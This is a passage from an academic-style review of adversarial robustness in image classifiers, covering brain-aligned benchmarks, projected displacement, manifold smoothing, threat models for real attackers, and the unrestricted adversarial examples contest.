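If perturbations that fool networks have only a weak effect on people, making networks more like people might make them more robust. Hoak, Li and McDaniel tested this on 144 image models in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, a workshop paper published in January 2026. They used 105 benchmarks. Some compare a model's activations with recordings from primate visual cortex, some compare its answers with people's, and the rest measure accuracy on tasks such as recognising distorted pictures. The researchers then attacked each model within $L_\infty$ radii of 0.25/255, 0.5/255 and 1/255.

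Average scores predicted robustness poorly. At the smallest radius, average similarity to brain recordings explained 9% of the variation in robust accuracy between models, average similarity to human behaviour 6%, and average task score 19%. At a radius of 1/255, none of the three averages was a statistically significant predictor.

Some individual benchmarks tracked robustness more closely. Models tended to be more robust if they responded to textures as the visual cortex does, or if they classified images by shape when shape and texture conflicted, as in an image of a cat with the texture of elephant skin. Hoak and colleagues conclude that training models to do well on these benchmarks could make them more robust.

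That conclusion goes further than the evidence. With 105 benchmarks and three radii there are 315 correlations, so a few would look strong by chance. Some of the 144 models had also had adversarial training, which might cause both the robustness and the human-like use of shape. The robust models clustered tightly by benchmark score, as we would expect if many shared a training method. A better test would be to train the same network with and without a benchmark as an extra goal and then attack both versions.

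Hoak and colleagues had to leave out seven models whose first layers imitate the primary visual cortex, because those layers interfere with the gradients that the attacks need. They suggest that earlier studies may have overestimated how robust such models are. Robustness is also a weak sign of human-like perception, since Reznik and colleagues found that robust classifiers do not categorise pictures as people do.

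## Permitted changes inferred from labelled data

A perceptual distance measures how different two pictures look, but many visible changes don't affect the label. Labelled training pictures give more direct evidence of which changes do. Changing a picture of a lionfish into one of a fire truck must change the label, but an equally large change in another direction may not. A definition can therefore allow only small changes in directions that lead to other classes and large changes elsewhere. These directions differ from picture to picture, so the perturbation set does too.

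### Safe and unsafe directions

*Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* turns this idea into a measure called *projected displacement*. A direction $u$ is *unsafe* at an input $x$ if moving far enough along it leads to a legitimate input with a different true label, and *safe* otherwise. Let $g^*(x, u)$ be the distance we can move along $u$ before the label changes. The *threat* of a perturbation $\delta$ is then

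$$d^*(x, \delta) = \sup_{u \text{ unsafe}} \frac{\max(\delta \cdot u,\, 0)}{g^*(x, u)}$$

The product $\delta \cdot u$ is how far $\delta$ moves in the direction $u$, and dividing by $g^*$ expresses this as a fraction of the distance to the boundary. Movement away from the boundary counts as zero. The threat is the supremum of these fractions over all unsafe directions, and the perturbation set contains every perturbation with a threat of at most 1.

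In a one-dimensional example, numbers from 0 upward are labelled + and the rest are labelled −. The input 0.15 has one unsafe direction, to the left, where the boundary is 0.15 away. A step of 0.1 to the left has a threat of 0.67, a step of 0.2 to the left has a threat of 1.33, and any step to the right has a threat of 0. The permitted set therefore contains every number from 0 upward, while a ball of radius 0.15 around the input would stop at 0.3.

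The main theorem is that the true labelling function is robust at threshold 1. If $\delta$ changes the true label, then its direction, $\delta / \|\delta\|_2$, is unsafe and $\delta$ has passed the boundary in that direction, so $\|\delta\|_2 > g^*$ and the threat is above 1. The permitted set therefore contains no legitimate input with a different true label. Any error a classifier makes on a legitimate input in the set is a real mistake, and the perfect classifier no longer fails the test.

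The set can still leave out harmless changes, because each unsafe direction excludes everything beyond a flat boundary. Suppose $x$ is at the origin of a plane and the other class fills only a disc of radius 1 around (4, 0). The point (5, 100) is far from the disc, but the change from $x$ to it moves 5 units in a direction where the label changes after 3, so its threat is at least 5/3, or about 1.67.

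### Estimating the set from training pictures

Nobody knows $g^*$ for photographs, so the researchers estimate it. For an ImageNet picture, they take 50 training pictures from each of the other 999 classes and treat the direction towards each one as unsafe. To cover the variety within a class, they start with a random picture and keep adding the one least similar to those already chosen. They then assume that the label changes at a fraction $\beta = 1/2$ of the distance to each chosen picture. If the original picture shows a lionfish and a chosen picture shows a fire truck, then with $\beta = 1$ the fire truck would have a threat of exactly 1 from that direction and could count as a permitted version of the lionfish. The halfway point is a guess, since the real boundary could be nearer or further away.

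Suppose $x$ is at the origin and the nearest picture of another class is at (4, 0). If no other picture affects the assumed boundary, it crosses the first axis 2 units from $x$.

| Perturbation | $L_2$ size | Movement towards the other class | Threat | Permitted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 10) | 10.05 | 1 | 0.5 | yes |
| (3, 0) | 3 | 3 | 1.5 | no |
| (−3, 0) | 3 | none | 0 | yes |

No $L_2$ ball around $x$ can include (1, 10) and exclude (3, 0). The set is also easy to search, because if an attack produces a perturbation with a threat of 1.5, dividing it by 1.5 brings it back to the edge of the set. This rescaling doesn't work for DreamSim, the learned distance for whole pictures. Projected displacement also needs no pretrained network or human judgements of similarity, which helps with data that people find hard to compare.

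Points 2 units along the first axis are equally far from (0, 0) and (4, 0), so the estimated set, where the threat is at most 1, contains the changed pictures that are at least as close to the original, in $L_2$ distance, as to any chosen picture of another class. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2019), in *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints*, had already used nearly the same set for adversarial training. They replaced the norm ball with the *Voronoi cell* of each training picture, the region closer to it than to any other training picture, and in practice counted only nearby pictures of other classes.

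They argued that norm balls use training data inefficiently. Suppose two classes lie on parallel flat sheets 2 units apart, and an attacker can lift a point half a unit off its sheet. A ball of radius 1 around a training point contains lifted points up to 0.87 units away along the sheet. The Voronoi rule classifies lifted points correctly up to 1.41 units from the training point, even if a training point of the other class is directly above them. The balls therefore need more training points than the Voronoi rule, by a factor that grows at least as fast as $2^{k/2}$, where $k$ is the number of dimensions of the sheet.

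On MNIST, their classifier kept 76.3% accuracy under $L_\infty$ attacks of radius 0.4, compared with 2.6% for a classifier that Mądry and colleagues trained at radius 0.3. On CIFAR-10, the two methods performed equally well on average across radii. The MNIST result may not be an improvement. The digits that Tramèr and colleagues redrew show that a classifier that keeps the original label at radius 0.4 may be over-invariant.

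### The ImageNet test

To test projected displacement, the researchers applied 150 corruptions (30 types at five strengths) to 5,000 ImageNet pictures and assumed that all of them preserve the label. For changes that certainly alter the label, they replaced one picture with another from a different class. Many harmless corruptions were as large in $L_\infty$ as these replacements, so no $L_\infty$ radius could separate the two groups. On average, both projected displacement and DreamSim could exclude the replacements and still permit most of the corruptions.

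The table shows results for one photograph of a lionfish at the highest strength tested. The last row gives the thresholds the researchers used, which are about half the average value for a replacement.

| Change | $L_\infty$ | Projected displacement | DreamSim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement by another class | 0.90 | 3.30 | 0.64 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.88 | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| Motion blur | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.18 |
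| JPEG compression | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Brightness | 0.47 | 1.41 | 0.20 |
| Fog | 0.61 | 1.87 | 0.49 |
| Snow | 0.82 | 2.53 | 0.53 |
| *Threshold* | *0.5* | *1* | *0.25* |

Projected displacement permits strong noise but excludes a brighter picture, while DreamSim does the reverse. This is probably because random noise is nearly at right angles to the direction towards any particular photograph, so it hardly moves the lionfish picture towards another class, whereas brightening every pixel moves it towards every bright photograph in the collection. Fog and snow also lighten large areas, though when very heavy they may hide the fish as well.

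The test is also easy in one respect, because all of its label-changing perturbations replace the whole picture, and smaller edits are harder to exclude. At threshold 1, the set contains every perturbation whose $L_2$ size is less than half the distance to the nearest chosen picture. Tramèr and colleagues, for example, replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple, a change of size 19. Projected displacement can exclude this change only if some chosen picture is less than 38 units from the original. Two pictures of 224 by 224 pixels are that far apart if their colour values typically differ by a tenth of the full range, and unrelated photographs usually differ by much more. The set would therefore almost certainly permit this change. It would probably also permit the perturbations of size 30 with which Gaziv and colleagues changed what most people saw.

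Six robust ImageNet classifiers from RobustBench had robust accuracies between 4% and 25% within an $L_\infty$ ball of radius 16/255. When the perturbations also had to have a low threat, the accuracies were between 13% and 32%. XCiT-L12 rose from 4%, the lowest of the six, to 17%, which put it ahead of a network that had been more accurate under $L_\infty$ alone.

*Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* interprets the higher scores as a sign that the extra condition removes unsafe perturbations. The scores are weak evidence of this, since removing perturbations from a set can never lower robust accuracy. By the paper's formula, the threat limit in this test was 16/255 (about 0.06), whereas the theorem uses 1. At a limit of 1, the condition would exclude almost nothing from so small a ball, so the test excluded many perturbations that are harmless under the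 theory. The researchers ran a standard $L_\infty$ attack and then moved its results into the smaller set. An attack designed for that set might well lower the scores.

Two refinements made little difference to these scores. The first counts only the pixels of the main object. In one example, this cut the threat of a change to the background from 1.4 to 0 and raised the threat of a change to the object from 0.68 to 1.78. The second requires less stability in directions that lead to similar classes, such as from one breed of hound to another.

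### What the training pictures leave out

Computing projected displacement exactly is circular, because it requires the true label at every point along every direction, and anyone with those labels would already have a perfect classifier. Tramèr and colleagues' lemma about aligned distances has the same problem.

The estimated version avoids the circularity, but it is based only on the pictures collected. Suppose the worked example has a third class around (0, 12), and nobody has collected a picture of it. Moving from the origin to (0, 12) then has a threat of 0, so the definition requires a classifier to keep its original answer on an input that belongs to the third class. Adding one picture at (0, 12) raises the threat of that move to 2. It also raises the threat of (1, 10) from 0.5 to 1.67, so a perturbation that looked harmless is now excluded. Fifty pictures of pineapples leave similar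 gaps, because they cannot show a pineapple in every place where a bird might sit.

The only limit on a perturbation in a safe direction is the legal range of pixel values. In the original example, (1, 1000) has the same threat as (1, 10). The researchers accept that their measure cannot detect when a picture no longer shows anything recognisable. Its errors are fairly easy to inspect, however, because each threat comes from a particular training picture. A person can look at that picture and decide whether the perturbation leads towards it.

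### Randomized manifold smoothing

Projected displacement uses pictures of other classes to find changes to forbid. Niazi and colleagues instead use similar pictures to find changes to permit, and then certify them. Their method, *randomized manifold smoothing*, assumes that realistic pictures lie near a curved surface, or manifold, with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels. It estimates the directions of this surface around a picture $x$ as follows:

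1. Find the 500 training pictures closest to $x$ in $L_2$ distance.
2. Calculate the directions $u_j$ in which these neighbours vary, and the variance $\lambda_j$ along each.
3. Make noisy copies of $x$, adding Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2 \lambda_j$ in each direction, and return the classifier's most common answer.

Ordinary randomized smoothing requires equal noise in every direction. Niazi and colleagues achieve this by *whitening*, which measures each direction in units of the neighbours' standard deviation, $\sqrt{\lambda_j}$. The noise then has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ in every direction that the neighbours span, so the formula from Cohen and colleagues applies. If the top label wins with probability at least $p_A$, the certified radius in the new units is $r = \sigma\, \Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. In the original units, the ball becomes an ellipsoid:

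$$U(x) = \Big\{ x + \sum_j \sqrt{\lambda_j}\, v_j u_j \;:\; \|v\|_2 \leq r \Big\}$$

Suppose the neighbours have a standard deviation of 3 in one direction and 0.5 in another. If $\sigma = 0.5$ and the classifier gives the same label to 99% of noisy copies, $r$ is about 1.16, so the ellipsoid extends 3.5 units in the first direction and 0.6 in the second.

The ellipsoid has no width in most directions, because five hundred neighbours vary in at most 499 directions and the pictures in the main experiment contain 150,528 colour values. Changing a single pixel almost always takes a picture out of the certified set, and so does rounding its colour values to save it as an ordinary file. The certified rotations had the same weakness.

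Niazi and colleagues compared their method, manifold smoothing, with ordinary smoothing on four tasks. One classifier detected smiles in photographs of celebrities, and another labelled each pixel of a face by feature, such as an eye or a lip. For ImageNet, they added the noise to a list of numbers representing visual concepts instead of to the pixels, so those certificates do not define a set of pictures. The fourth task was to pick the right caption for a photograph from choices that included misleading ones. At $\sigma = 0.1$, the right caption came first for 41.5% of photographs with manifold smoothing and for 3.1% with ordinary smoothing. For the other three tasks, the table gives certified accuracy, the share of answers that are correct and have a certificate, however small its radius.

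| $\sigma$ | Smiles, ordinary | Smiles, manifold | Face parts, ordinary | Face parts, manifold | ImageNet, ordinary | ImageNet, manifold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 93.0% | 92.0% | 94.3% | 95.1% | 67.1% | 68.1% |
| 0.1 | 72.0% | 92.0% | 90.5% | 94.0% | 45.8% | 68.6% |
| 0.5 | 45.0% | 92.0% | 26.9% | 84.3% | 0.0% | 63.8% |
| 1.0 | 45.0% | 86.0% | 27.0% | 67.8% | 0.0% | 47.2% |

The 45% arises because, with that much noise, ordinary smoothing labels every face "no smile", which is correct for 45 of the 100 test faces. Ordinary smoothing also works best when the underlying classifier has been trained on noisy pictures, and these classifiers had not been.

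The more basic problem in the smile task is that the method ignores labels when it chooses neighbours, so the nearest pictures to a smiling face can include faces that are not smiling. The direction from one to the other is unsafe under projected displacement, but manifold smoothing treats it as natural variation. Niazi and colleagues report that their noisy copies showed altered smiles and open or closed mouths, which they present as a sign that the noise is meaningful. For a smile detector, some of those copies may have a different true label.

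The certified changes are much smaller than those in the noisy copies. At $\sigma = 1$, the noise has a typical length of about 22 in the whitened units, while the average certified radius was 1.16. This makes the certified set less likely to contain a face that has stopped smiling, but the method doesn't rule this out, and checking would require people to label faces from the set. Choosing neighbours from the same class would reduce the risk, but it would require a label for $x$.

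### Equal noise settings, unequal regions

The table compares the two methods at the same $\sigma$, but $\sigma$ means different things in each. At $\sigma = 1$ on the smile task, ordinary noise has a typical $L_2$ size of 388, compared with about 60 for manifold noise. To find out how much this matters, Niazi and colleagues tested two intermediate methods whose noise had the same overall size as manifold noise. One spread the noise equally over all directions, and the other equally over the directions in which the neighbours vary.

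| $\sigma$ | Ordinary smoothing | Same size, all directions | Same size, neighbours' directions | Manifold smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 72% | 92% | 92% | 92% |
| 0.5 | 45% | 80% | 89% | 91% |
| 1.0 | 45% | 47% | 82% | 86% |
| 2.0 | 45% | 45% | 69% | 72% |

At $\sigma = 0.5$, using less noise accounts for 35 points of the 46-point gap between ordinary and manifold smoothing. At $\sigma = 1$, nearly all of the improvement comes from restricting the noise to the neighbours' directions. Matching the noise to the variance in each direction adds only two to four points in the last three rows, which is two to four of the 100 test faces.

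Noise of equal size can certify very different sets. At $\sigma = 1$, noise spread over all directions certifies a ball with a radius of at most about 0.23, while the manifold ellipsoid extends roughly 3 units in a typical direction among its 499 and not at all in the other 150,000. Neither set contains the other, so the certified accuracies are not directly comparable. The ball is suited to defending against an attacker who can change any pixel, while the ellipsoid would be suited to checking whether ordinary variation between faces affects the answer, provided the neighbours capture that variation. The neighbours are more likely to do so for centred portraits than for general photographs, where moving an object sideways can change which pictures count as neighbours.

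### A guarantee tied to the original picture

The certificate also assumes that the noise stays the same when an attacker changes the input, which may not hold in use. Let $g_x$ be the smoothed classifier whose noise comes from the neighbours of $x$. The theorem guarantees that $g_x(z) = g_x(x)$ for every $z$ in the ellipsoid. But if an attacker changes $x$ into $z$, the deployed system receives only $z$. It takes its noise from the neighbours of $z$ and returns $g_z(z)$, which the theorem does not cover. Ordinary smoothing avoids this problem because it uses the same noise for every picture. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) raises the same objection to earlier methods that vary the noise with the input.

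Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2021), in *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing*, worked out how serious this is for methods that vary only the amount of noise. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, so noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 nearly always has a length close to 27.7, give or take about 0.35. Reducing the standard deviation by 5% lowers the typical length to 26.3, so the two kinds of noise hardly overlap. A classifier could in principle give one answer to nearly all copies of a picture with the first kind of noise and another to nearly all copies of the same picture with the second.

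They calculated how close the two noise levels must be for any certificate to be possible. For a label that wins on 99.9% of noisy copies, the noise level at the changed picture must be at least 90.8% of the level at the original on MNIST, 95.3% on CIFAR-10 and 99.4% on ImageNet. Certifying a useful distance requires the levels to be even closer.

Manifold smoothing can change the directions of the noise as well as its amount. If $x$ and $z$ have the same 500 neighbours, their noise is identical and the guarantee carries over. Replacing even one neighbour usually tilts the set of directions slightly, and noise confined to two different flat sets of directions has essentially no overlap. Real classifiers are unlikely to depend on such a difference, so $g_z(z)$ may usually agree with $g_x(z)$, but a certificate is supposed to hold in every case.

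Two known methods repair certificates when the noise varies. Súkeník and colleagues let the amount of noise change very slowly from picture to picture and account for that change in the proof, which gives valid certificates but leaves little freedom to adapt the noise. *Data-Dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2020) keeps a memory of every region the system has certified and prevents regions with different answers from overlapping. In its experiments on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, no such regions overlapped, so this safeguard was never needed. With this method, however, the guarantee for a picture can depend on which pictures came before it. If the attacker's version arrives first, the memory contains nothing about the original.

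## Inputs the attacker makes from scratch

All the definitions so far start with an original input and specify how an attacker may change it. But someone writing a new spam email has no original. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) looked at what attackers of real systems can do and concluded that the usual rules for studying small perturbations fitted none of these cases well.

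### Five kinds of attacker

They sort attackers by what they are free to submit.

| Case | Starting input? | What limits the attacker | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable change | yes | people must not be able to tell the result from the original | none found |
| Content-preserving change | yes | the content of the original must survive | a pirate alters a pay-per-view boxing match to get it past a copyright filter |
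| Non-suspicious input | no | the input must seem real to people | an advertisement hides a command to a voice assistant |
| Content-constrained input | no | the input must carry some kind of content or do some job | a spammer makes a picture that advertises a product |
| Unconstrained input | no | nothing | a thief tries to unlock a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

In the first two cases, the attacker is given a starting input and cannot choose it. In the other three, there may be no starting input. For example, the pirate has to show a particular boxing match, while the spammer can use any picture that advertises the product. Malware can likewise take any form that still does its harm.

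Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service whose attackers would need to make an undetectable change, and found no convincing example. Subtlety often helps an attacker, for instance by making the attack easier to deny, but an attacker who cannot make an undetectable change can usually make a slightly visible one or start from a different input. For example, pirates crop films or re-record them from a television screen, and their viewers tolerate the difference.

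The people around a classifier can change which case applies. If a guard watches a door with a face recognition camera, a banned visitor needs a disguise that looks like a real face, but without the guard the visitor can use anything that fools the camera. The voice assistant example also depends on somebody listening and on the device not confirming the command aloud.

### Did defences against small changes meet a security need?

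Gilmer and colleagues argue that they did not. Their argument has four premises:

1. Research that claims to improve security should model something a real attacker would plausibly do.
2. The standard test gives the attacker a random input and allows only changes within a norm ball.
3. No known attacker has to work within those limits.
4. Attackers who ignore the limits have easier methods, and some defences make those methods work better.

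If all four are true, a higher score on the standard test does not show that a system is more secure.

The first premise is hard to dispute, and it applies only to papers that claim a security benefit. Gilmer and colleagues support the second by listing well over fifty papers that used the standard rules.

To support the third, they examined the examples that such papers give. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over or put a bag over it. An impostor at a checkpoint would prefer a good prosthetic mask to specially patterned glasses, because the mask also fools the guard. The nearest fit is probably a driver who wants a number plate that cameras misread but looks normal to the police. Even this driver would do better with a clear spray that overexposes the photograph, since it also works when a person checks the picture.

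The fourth premise rests on the *test set attack*, in which the attacker submits ordinary, unmodified inputs until the classifier gets one wrong. In Hou and Liu's CIFAR-10 experiments, adversarial training at 8/255 lowered accuracy on unmodified images from 95.1% to 84.1%. An attacker who submits random images would therefore need about 20 attempts on average to fool the ordinary network, but only about six to fool the adversarially trained one.

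Gilmer and colleagues also attacked the digit classifier of Mądry and colleagues, which nobody had broken within its $L_\infty$ radius of 0.3. They changed only background pixels, leaving a margin of two pixels around every bright stroke. People could still read the digits, but the classifier got none of them right. Drawing a straight line across a digit at a random angle also fooled the classifier, after a median of six attempts, and required no knowledge of how it worked.

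One reply, from Mangal and colleagues, is that an attacker can make at least small changes, so robustness to them is a minimal requirement. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, also treat this robustness as necessary but not sufficient. This is a good reason to want classifiers to pass the test, but a weaker reason to rank imperfect classifiers by their robustness scores, because accuracy on unchanged inputs is also necessary and adversarial training usually reduces it in exchange for robustness.

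Whether that exchange is worthwhile depends on how often attackers appear, as Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, argues in a passage where he disagrees with his coauthors. Hou and Liu's robust network is 11 points less accurate than the ordinary one on unchanged pictures and 43.1 points more accurate under attacks of 8/255. If attackers supply a share $p$ of the pictures, the robust network makes fewer errors overall when $43.1p > 11(1-p)$, or when $p$ is above about 20%. For another robust model, which the paper uses as an example, the threshold was 7.1%.

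Goodfellow also argues that the number of errors matters less than how easily an attacker can find and repeat them. The test set attack works for someone who wants to post any offensive image, since one of many will probably get through, but not for someone who wants to post one particular photograph. A gradient-based perturbation can make an undefended network misclassify almost any photograph the attacker picks. This argument weakens the fourth premise, although the attacker could still add a patch or border instead of faint noise.

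The other reply is that the test shows what a model has learned, which Mangal and colleagues argued would matter even if no attacker existed. Gilmer and colleagues largely agree, but want researchers to present such work as a contribution to machine learning rather than to security. Carlini's *A crisis in adversarial machine learning* (2022) similarly separates three aims: general robustness, robustness to worst-case attacks and robustness to practical attacks. Norm balls can serve the first two aims without serving the third. This reply therefore doesn't refute the security argument, but that argument is no reason to stop studying small changes.

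### Robustness without an original

Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, give a definition that needs no starting input. Let $O$ be the set of inputs that look realistic to people and that they can label. An *unrestricted adversarial example* is any member of

$$\{x \in O : f(x) \neq c(x)\}$$

where $f$ is the classifier and $c$ the true labelling function, as before. Stability means nothing here, because there is no earlier prediction to preserve, and there is no original label either. Only the true-label definition remains, with a perturbation set that has grown to include every input in $O$. A robust classifier must be correct on every unambiguous input.

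Letting the attacker make inputs from scratch removes several of the earlier difficulties. A 3 redrawn as an 8 is an 8, and nobody has to choose a radius. Errors from over-sensitivity and over-invariance both count as wrong answers.

This standard is also much harder to meet. Even an ordinary test error on a clear picture now counts as a failure, so a classifier that gets 99.9% of such pictures right fails the standard. Robust accuracy no longer applies, because it is a share of starting inputs and the attacker doesn't need one.

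### Bird or bicycle

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposes a contest that would make this standard testable. Classifiers would have to tell birds from bicycles, and attackers could submit any picture of either. *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* (Brown and Olsson, 2018) suggests that attackers use photographs, 3D renderings, edited composites and the output of image generators.

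At least three people would judge each picture. It counted as an unambiguous bird only if every judge answered "definitely yes" to a bird and "definitely no" to a bicycle, and was confident that no other judge would answer the opposite. The organisers would discard a picture of a bird riding a bicycle. The bird also had to fill at least half of the picture, with no part hidden or cut off. It had to be real, not a toy or a painting, though a photorealistic rendering was allowed.

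Requiring unanimity protects defenders from unfair defeats, but it makes the result depend on the number of judges. If each judge independently finds 5% of clear pictures ambiguous, a panel of three will reject 14% of them and a panel of ten will reject 40%. The organisers expected that an attacker whose good picture was rejected would usually submit a similar one.

A classifier could answer "bird" or "bicycle", or it could abstain. To prevent it from always abstaining, the rules required it to answer correctly on 80% of a private set of ordinary pictures. It could abstain on any number of the attackers' pictures, but a single confident error, such as "bicycle" for a picture that every judge called a bird, would break the defence.

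Attackers would have the code and the trained model. The first defence to remain unbroken for 90 days after a prize was placed on it would win half the prize pool. Every new defence also had to withstand all previously submitted attacks. Defenders could appeal if they thought a picture was ambiguous, and the organisers would re-examine every rejected picture before paying the main prize.

Surviving for 90 days would have been good evidence of robustness, but not proof. An attacker who has the model can test photographs privately and submit only one that fails. If a classifier confidently mislabels one clear photograph in a million, checking three million gives a 95% chance of finding an error. But the rules let a defence take up to a minute per photograph on one graphics processor, so one processor might check only about 130,000 in 90 days, which gives a 12% chance of finding an error. A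 classifier could therefore survive partly because it was slow to test.

### What became of the contest

The organisers began with a warm-up against fixed attacks to check that the task was feasible. They expected people to beat it in uninteresting ways and published an example, a few lines of code that stopped both norm-ball attacks by adding random noise to the picture and hiding the network's confidence.

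The project's code repository, *unrestricted adversarial examples*, has a scoreboard on which each classifier may abstain on 20% of the pictures. An ordinary ImageNet network scored 92.2% against rotations and shifts, but 1.6% and 4.0% against the two norm-ball attacks. In December 2019, Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato entered an adversarially trained network that scored 100% against every attack.

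According to the project's April 2020 notes, preserved by the software index Ecosyste.ms, the organisers were verifying this entry and preparing to launch the full contest. Good First Issue's *unrestricted adversarial examples* page, updated in December 2025, shows no code changes after September 2020, and the full contest apparently never opened. The perfect score therefore shows only that a classifier could beat a known set of attacks, which the organisers had said from the start would not be enough.

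A later contest was also called "unrestricted", but entrants again had to start from a given input. Chen, Mao and colleagues (2021), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition*, gave them ImageNet pictures to alter. In the early rounds, part of the score depended on the LPIPS distance from the original. The organisers added this measure to stop people from submitting misclassified pictures they had found online, which would have been "meaningless in this competition". For a real attacker, though, finding such a picture may be the easiest method.

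In the final round, five people compared each altered picture with its original and judged whether the content was the same and how good the picture looked. This rewarded staying close to the original. The winning method, described in *Towards Transferable Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Minimum Changes* (Liu, Zhang and Zhang, 2022), still used norm balls, although the contest was meant to go beyond them. It tried a series of $L_\infty$ radii and kept the smallest one that fooled a separate group of networks.

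### Attacks with image generators

Song and colleagues had already made adversarial pictures without starting from an existing picture. An image generator turns a class and a list of random numbers $z$ into a picture. Their attack picked a class, such as the digit 3, and searched for a $z$ whose picture the target classifier misclassified but a second classifier labelled as a 3. It also kept $z$ close to a random starting point so the search did not produce the same picture every time.

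They used this attack on two certified digit classifiers, making 1,000 pictures of each digit. Every picture fooled the classifier by design, so they only had to check whether people saw the intended digit. Five people labelled each picture, and the majority label matched the intended one for 86.6% of the pictures made for one classifier and 88.8% of those made for the other. The second classifier had certificates at an $L_\infty$ radius of 0.1 for 94.2% of the test digits. These certificates were still valid, since they cover only pictures close to the test digits.

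For the digit 1, people confirmed that only 48.3% of the pictures made to fool one classifier, and 57.3% of those made to fool the other, showed a 1. Without human judges, the researchers would have counted more than 400 failed 1s as successes against each classifier. *AdvDiff* (2023), which uses a newer type of generator, gives one possible reason for such failures, which is that an earlier generator tended to draw the class that the attacker wanted the classifier to output. If a picture is meant to be a 0 and the classifier reads it as a 6, the classifier may be right because the generator drew a 6.

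Better generators reduce the problem. *Fine-grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2019) reports that at least two of three judges agreed with the intended label for 99.2% of 4,800 pictures of scenes and objects.

A defender can also learn to recognise the output of one generator. According to *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs* (2019), training a classifier on a fixed generator's pictures quickly protected it against Song and colleagues' attack, but not against a generator trained to fool the classifier. This fits Gilmer and colleagues' earlier, more general point that if an attack does not depend on the defender's model, it always draws inputs from the same distribution, so the defender can collect samples and train on them.

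These attacks are good at exposing a classifier that is not robust, but withstanding them does not prove robustness, because a generator produces only some of the pictures that people would recognise. A classifier that correctly classifies every picture from one generator may still fail on an ordinary photograph taken from an unusual angle.

### What human judgement costs

Researchers also use "unrestricted" for attacks that alter an existing photograph without a limit on the norm, and they often claim that people cannot see the changes. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) tested six such attacks with 346 people, who rated pictures from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). People noticed the changes from all six attacks. The least conspicuous attack averaged −0.5, against 0.6 for real photographs in the same test, and it fooled an adversarially trained classifier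 on only 8% of pictures. The most effective attack fooled the classifier on 92%, but its average rating was −1.7, the lowest of the six.

These ratings measure whether people noticed a change, not whether the picture's correct label stayed the same, so an obviously altered picture can still count as an error under Song and colleagues' definition. The study shows that automatic measures are a poor substitute for human ratings, since a combined score from eight of them ranked the attacks in almost the opposite order.

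One of these studies costs about £215 for 50 people to rate 100 pictures each, or about 4.3p per rating. That is cheap for checking whether an attack has succeeded, but far too expensive for adversarial training. Going through the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures 100 times produces five million attacked pictures, and three human judgements of each would cost about £645,000 at the same price.

A language model is a much cheaper judge. Fazlija and colleagues estimate that GPT-4o, a 2024 model, could rate nearly 3,000 pictures for about $5, but it flagged only 29% of the pictures from the least conspicuous attack. Newer models may well do better, but an attacker may be able to fool them too, as with learned distances. Rando and colleagues add that a defence could use the same judge to reject bad inputs, and would get a perfect score even when the judge was wrong.

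Rando and colleagues mainly discuss language models, whose attackers can usually write anything. This makes it hard to agree on what counts as an attack, because asking a model to repeat a harmful sentence produces harmful text without revealing a new weakness. They think loosely defined tests are useful for demonstrating a clear and immediate danger, but that scientific progress needs precisely defined problems like those norm balls once provided. They acknowledge the opposing view that the work has become harder because researchers now study real security problems instead of toy ones.

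The unrestricted definition describes what we want from a classifier better than any norm ball does, and one image that a few judges agree is misclassified is enough to show that a classifier falls short. But nobody can compute the set of inputs the definition covers, so nobody can certify that a classifier meets it, and a failed attack is weak evidence of safety. The definition is more useful as a goal and for refuting claims of robustness than as a training objective.

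Gilmer and colleagues suggest a compromise that needs less human judgement. People would approve several families of content-preserving changes in advance. Developers would train on some families, and testers would use the others. A good score would show that a classifier can handle at least some changes it was not trained for, though an attacker could still invent a change outside all the families.

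## When robustness to one set implies robustness to another

Gilmer and colleagues suggest training on some families of change and testing on others, which makes sense only if robustness can carry over from one perturbation set to another. This can happen in two ways. In transfer, a classifier that is robust to one set also withstands changes outside it. In reuse, researchers apply the training and certification methods built for one set to another set, producing a new classifier. Mangal and colleagues call $L_p$ robustness the bedrock for other kinds. Successful reuse supports this claim only with respect to methods, and doesn't show that a classifier trained on pixel noise will withstand a rotation.

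### Containment

A classifier that gives the original label throughout a perturbation set also gives it throughout every subset, so its robust accuracy on a subset is at least as high. Robustness to a subset does not guarantee robustness to the full set. For example, Hou and Liu's CIFAR-10 network trained at 4/255 lost much of its accuracy when the radius doubled.

Containment also links the norms. For a perturbation of $d$ values and any $p < q$,

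$$\|\delta\|_q \leq \|\delta\|_p \leq d^{\,1/p - 1/q}\, \|\delta\|_q$$

where $1/q$ is 0 for $L_\infty$. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and the square root of that is about 388. Changing every value by $\epsilon$ therefore makes a perturbation with an $L_2$ size of $388\epsilon$. An $L_2$ guarantee of radius 3 covers $L_\infty$ changes only up to $3/388 \approx 0.0077$, or about 2/255, which is half the usual $L_\infty$ radius for ImageNet.

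| Known guarantee | Implied $L_1$ radius | Implied $L_2$ radius | Implied $L_\infty$ radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| $L_1$, radius 100 | 100 | 0.26 | 0.17/255 |
| $L_2$, radius 3 | 3 | 3 | 2/255 |
| $L_\infty$, radius 4/255 | 0.016 | 0.016 | 4/255 |

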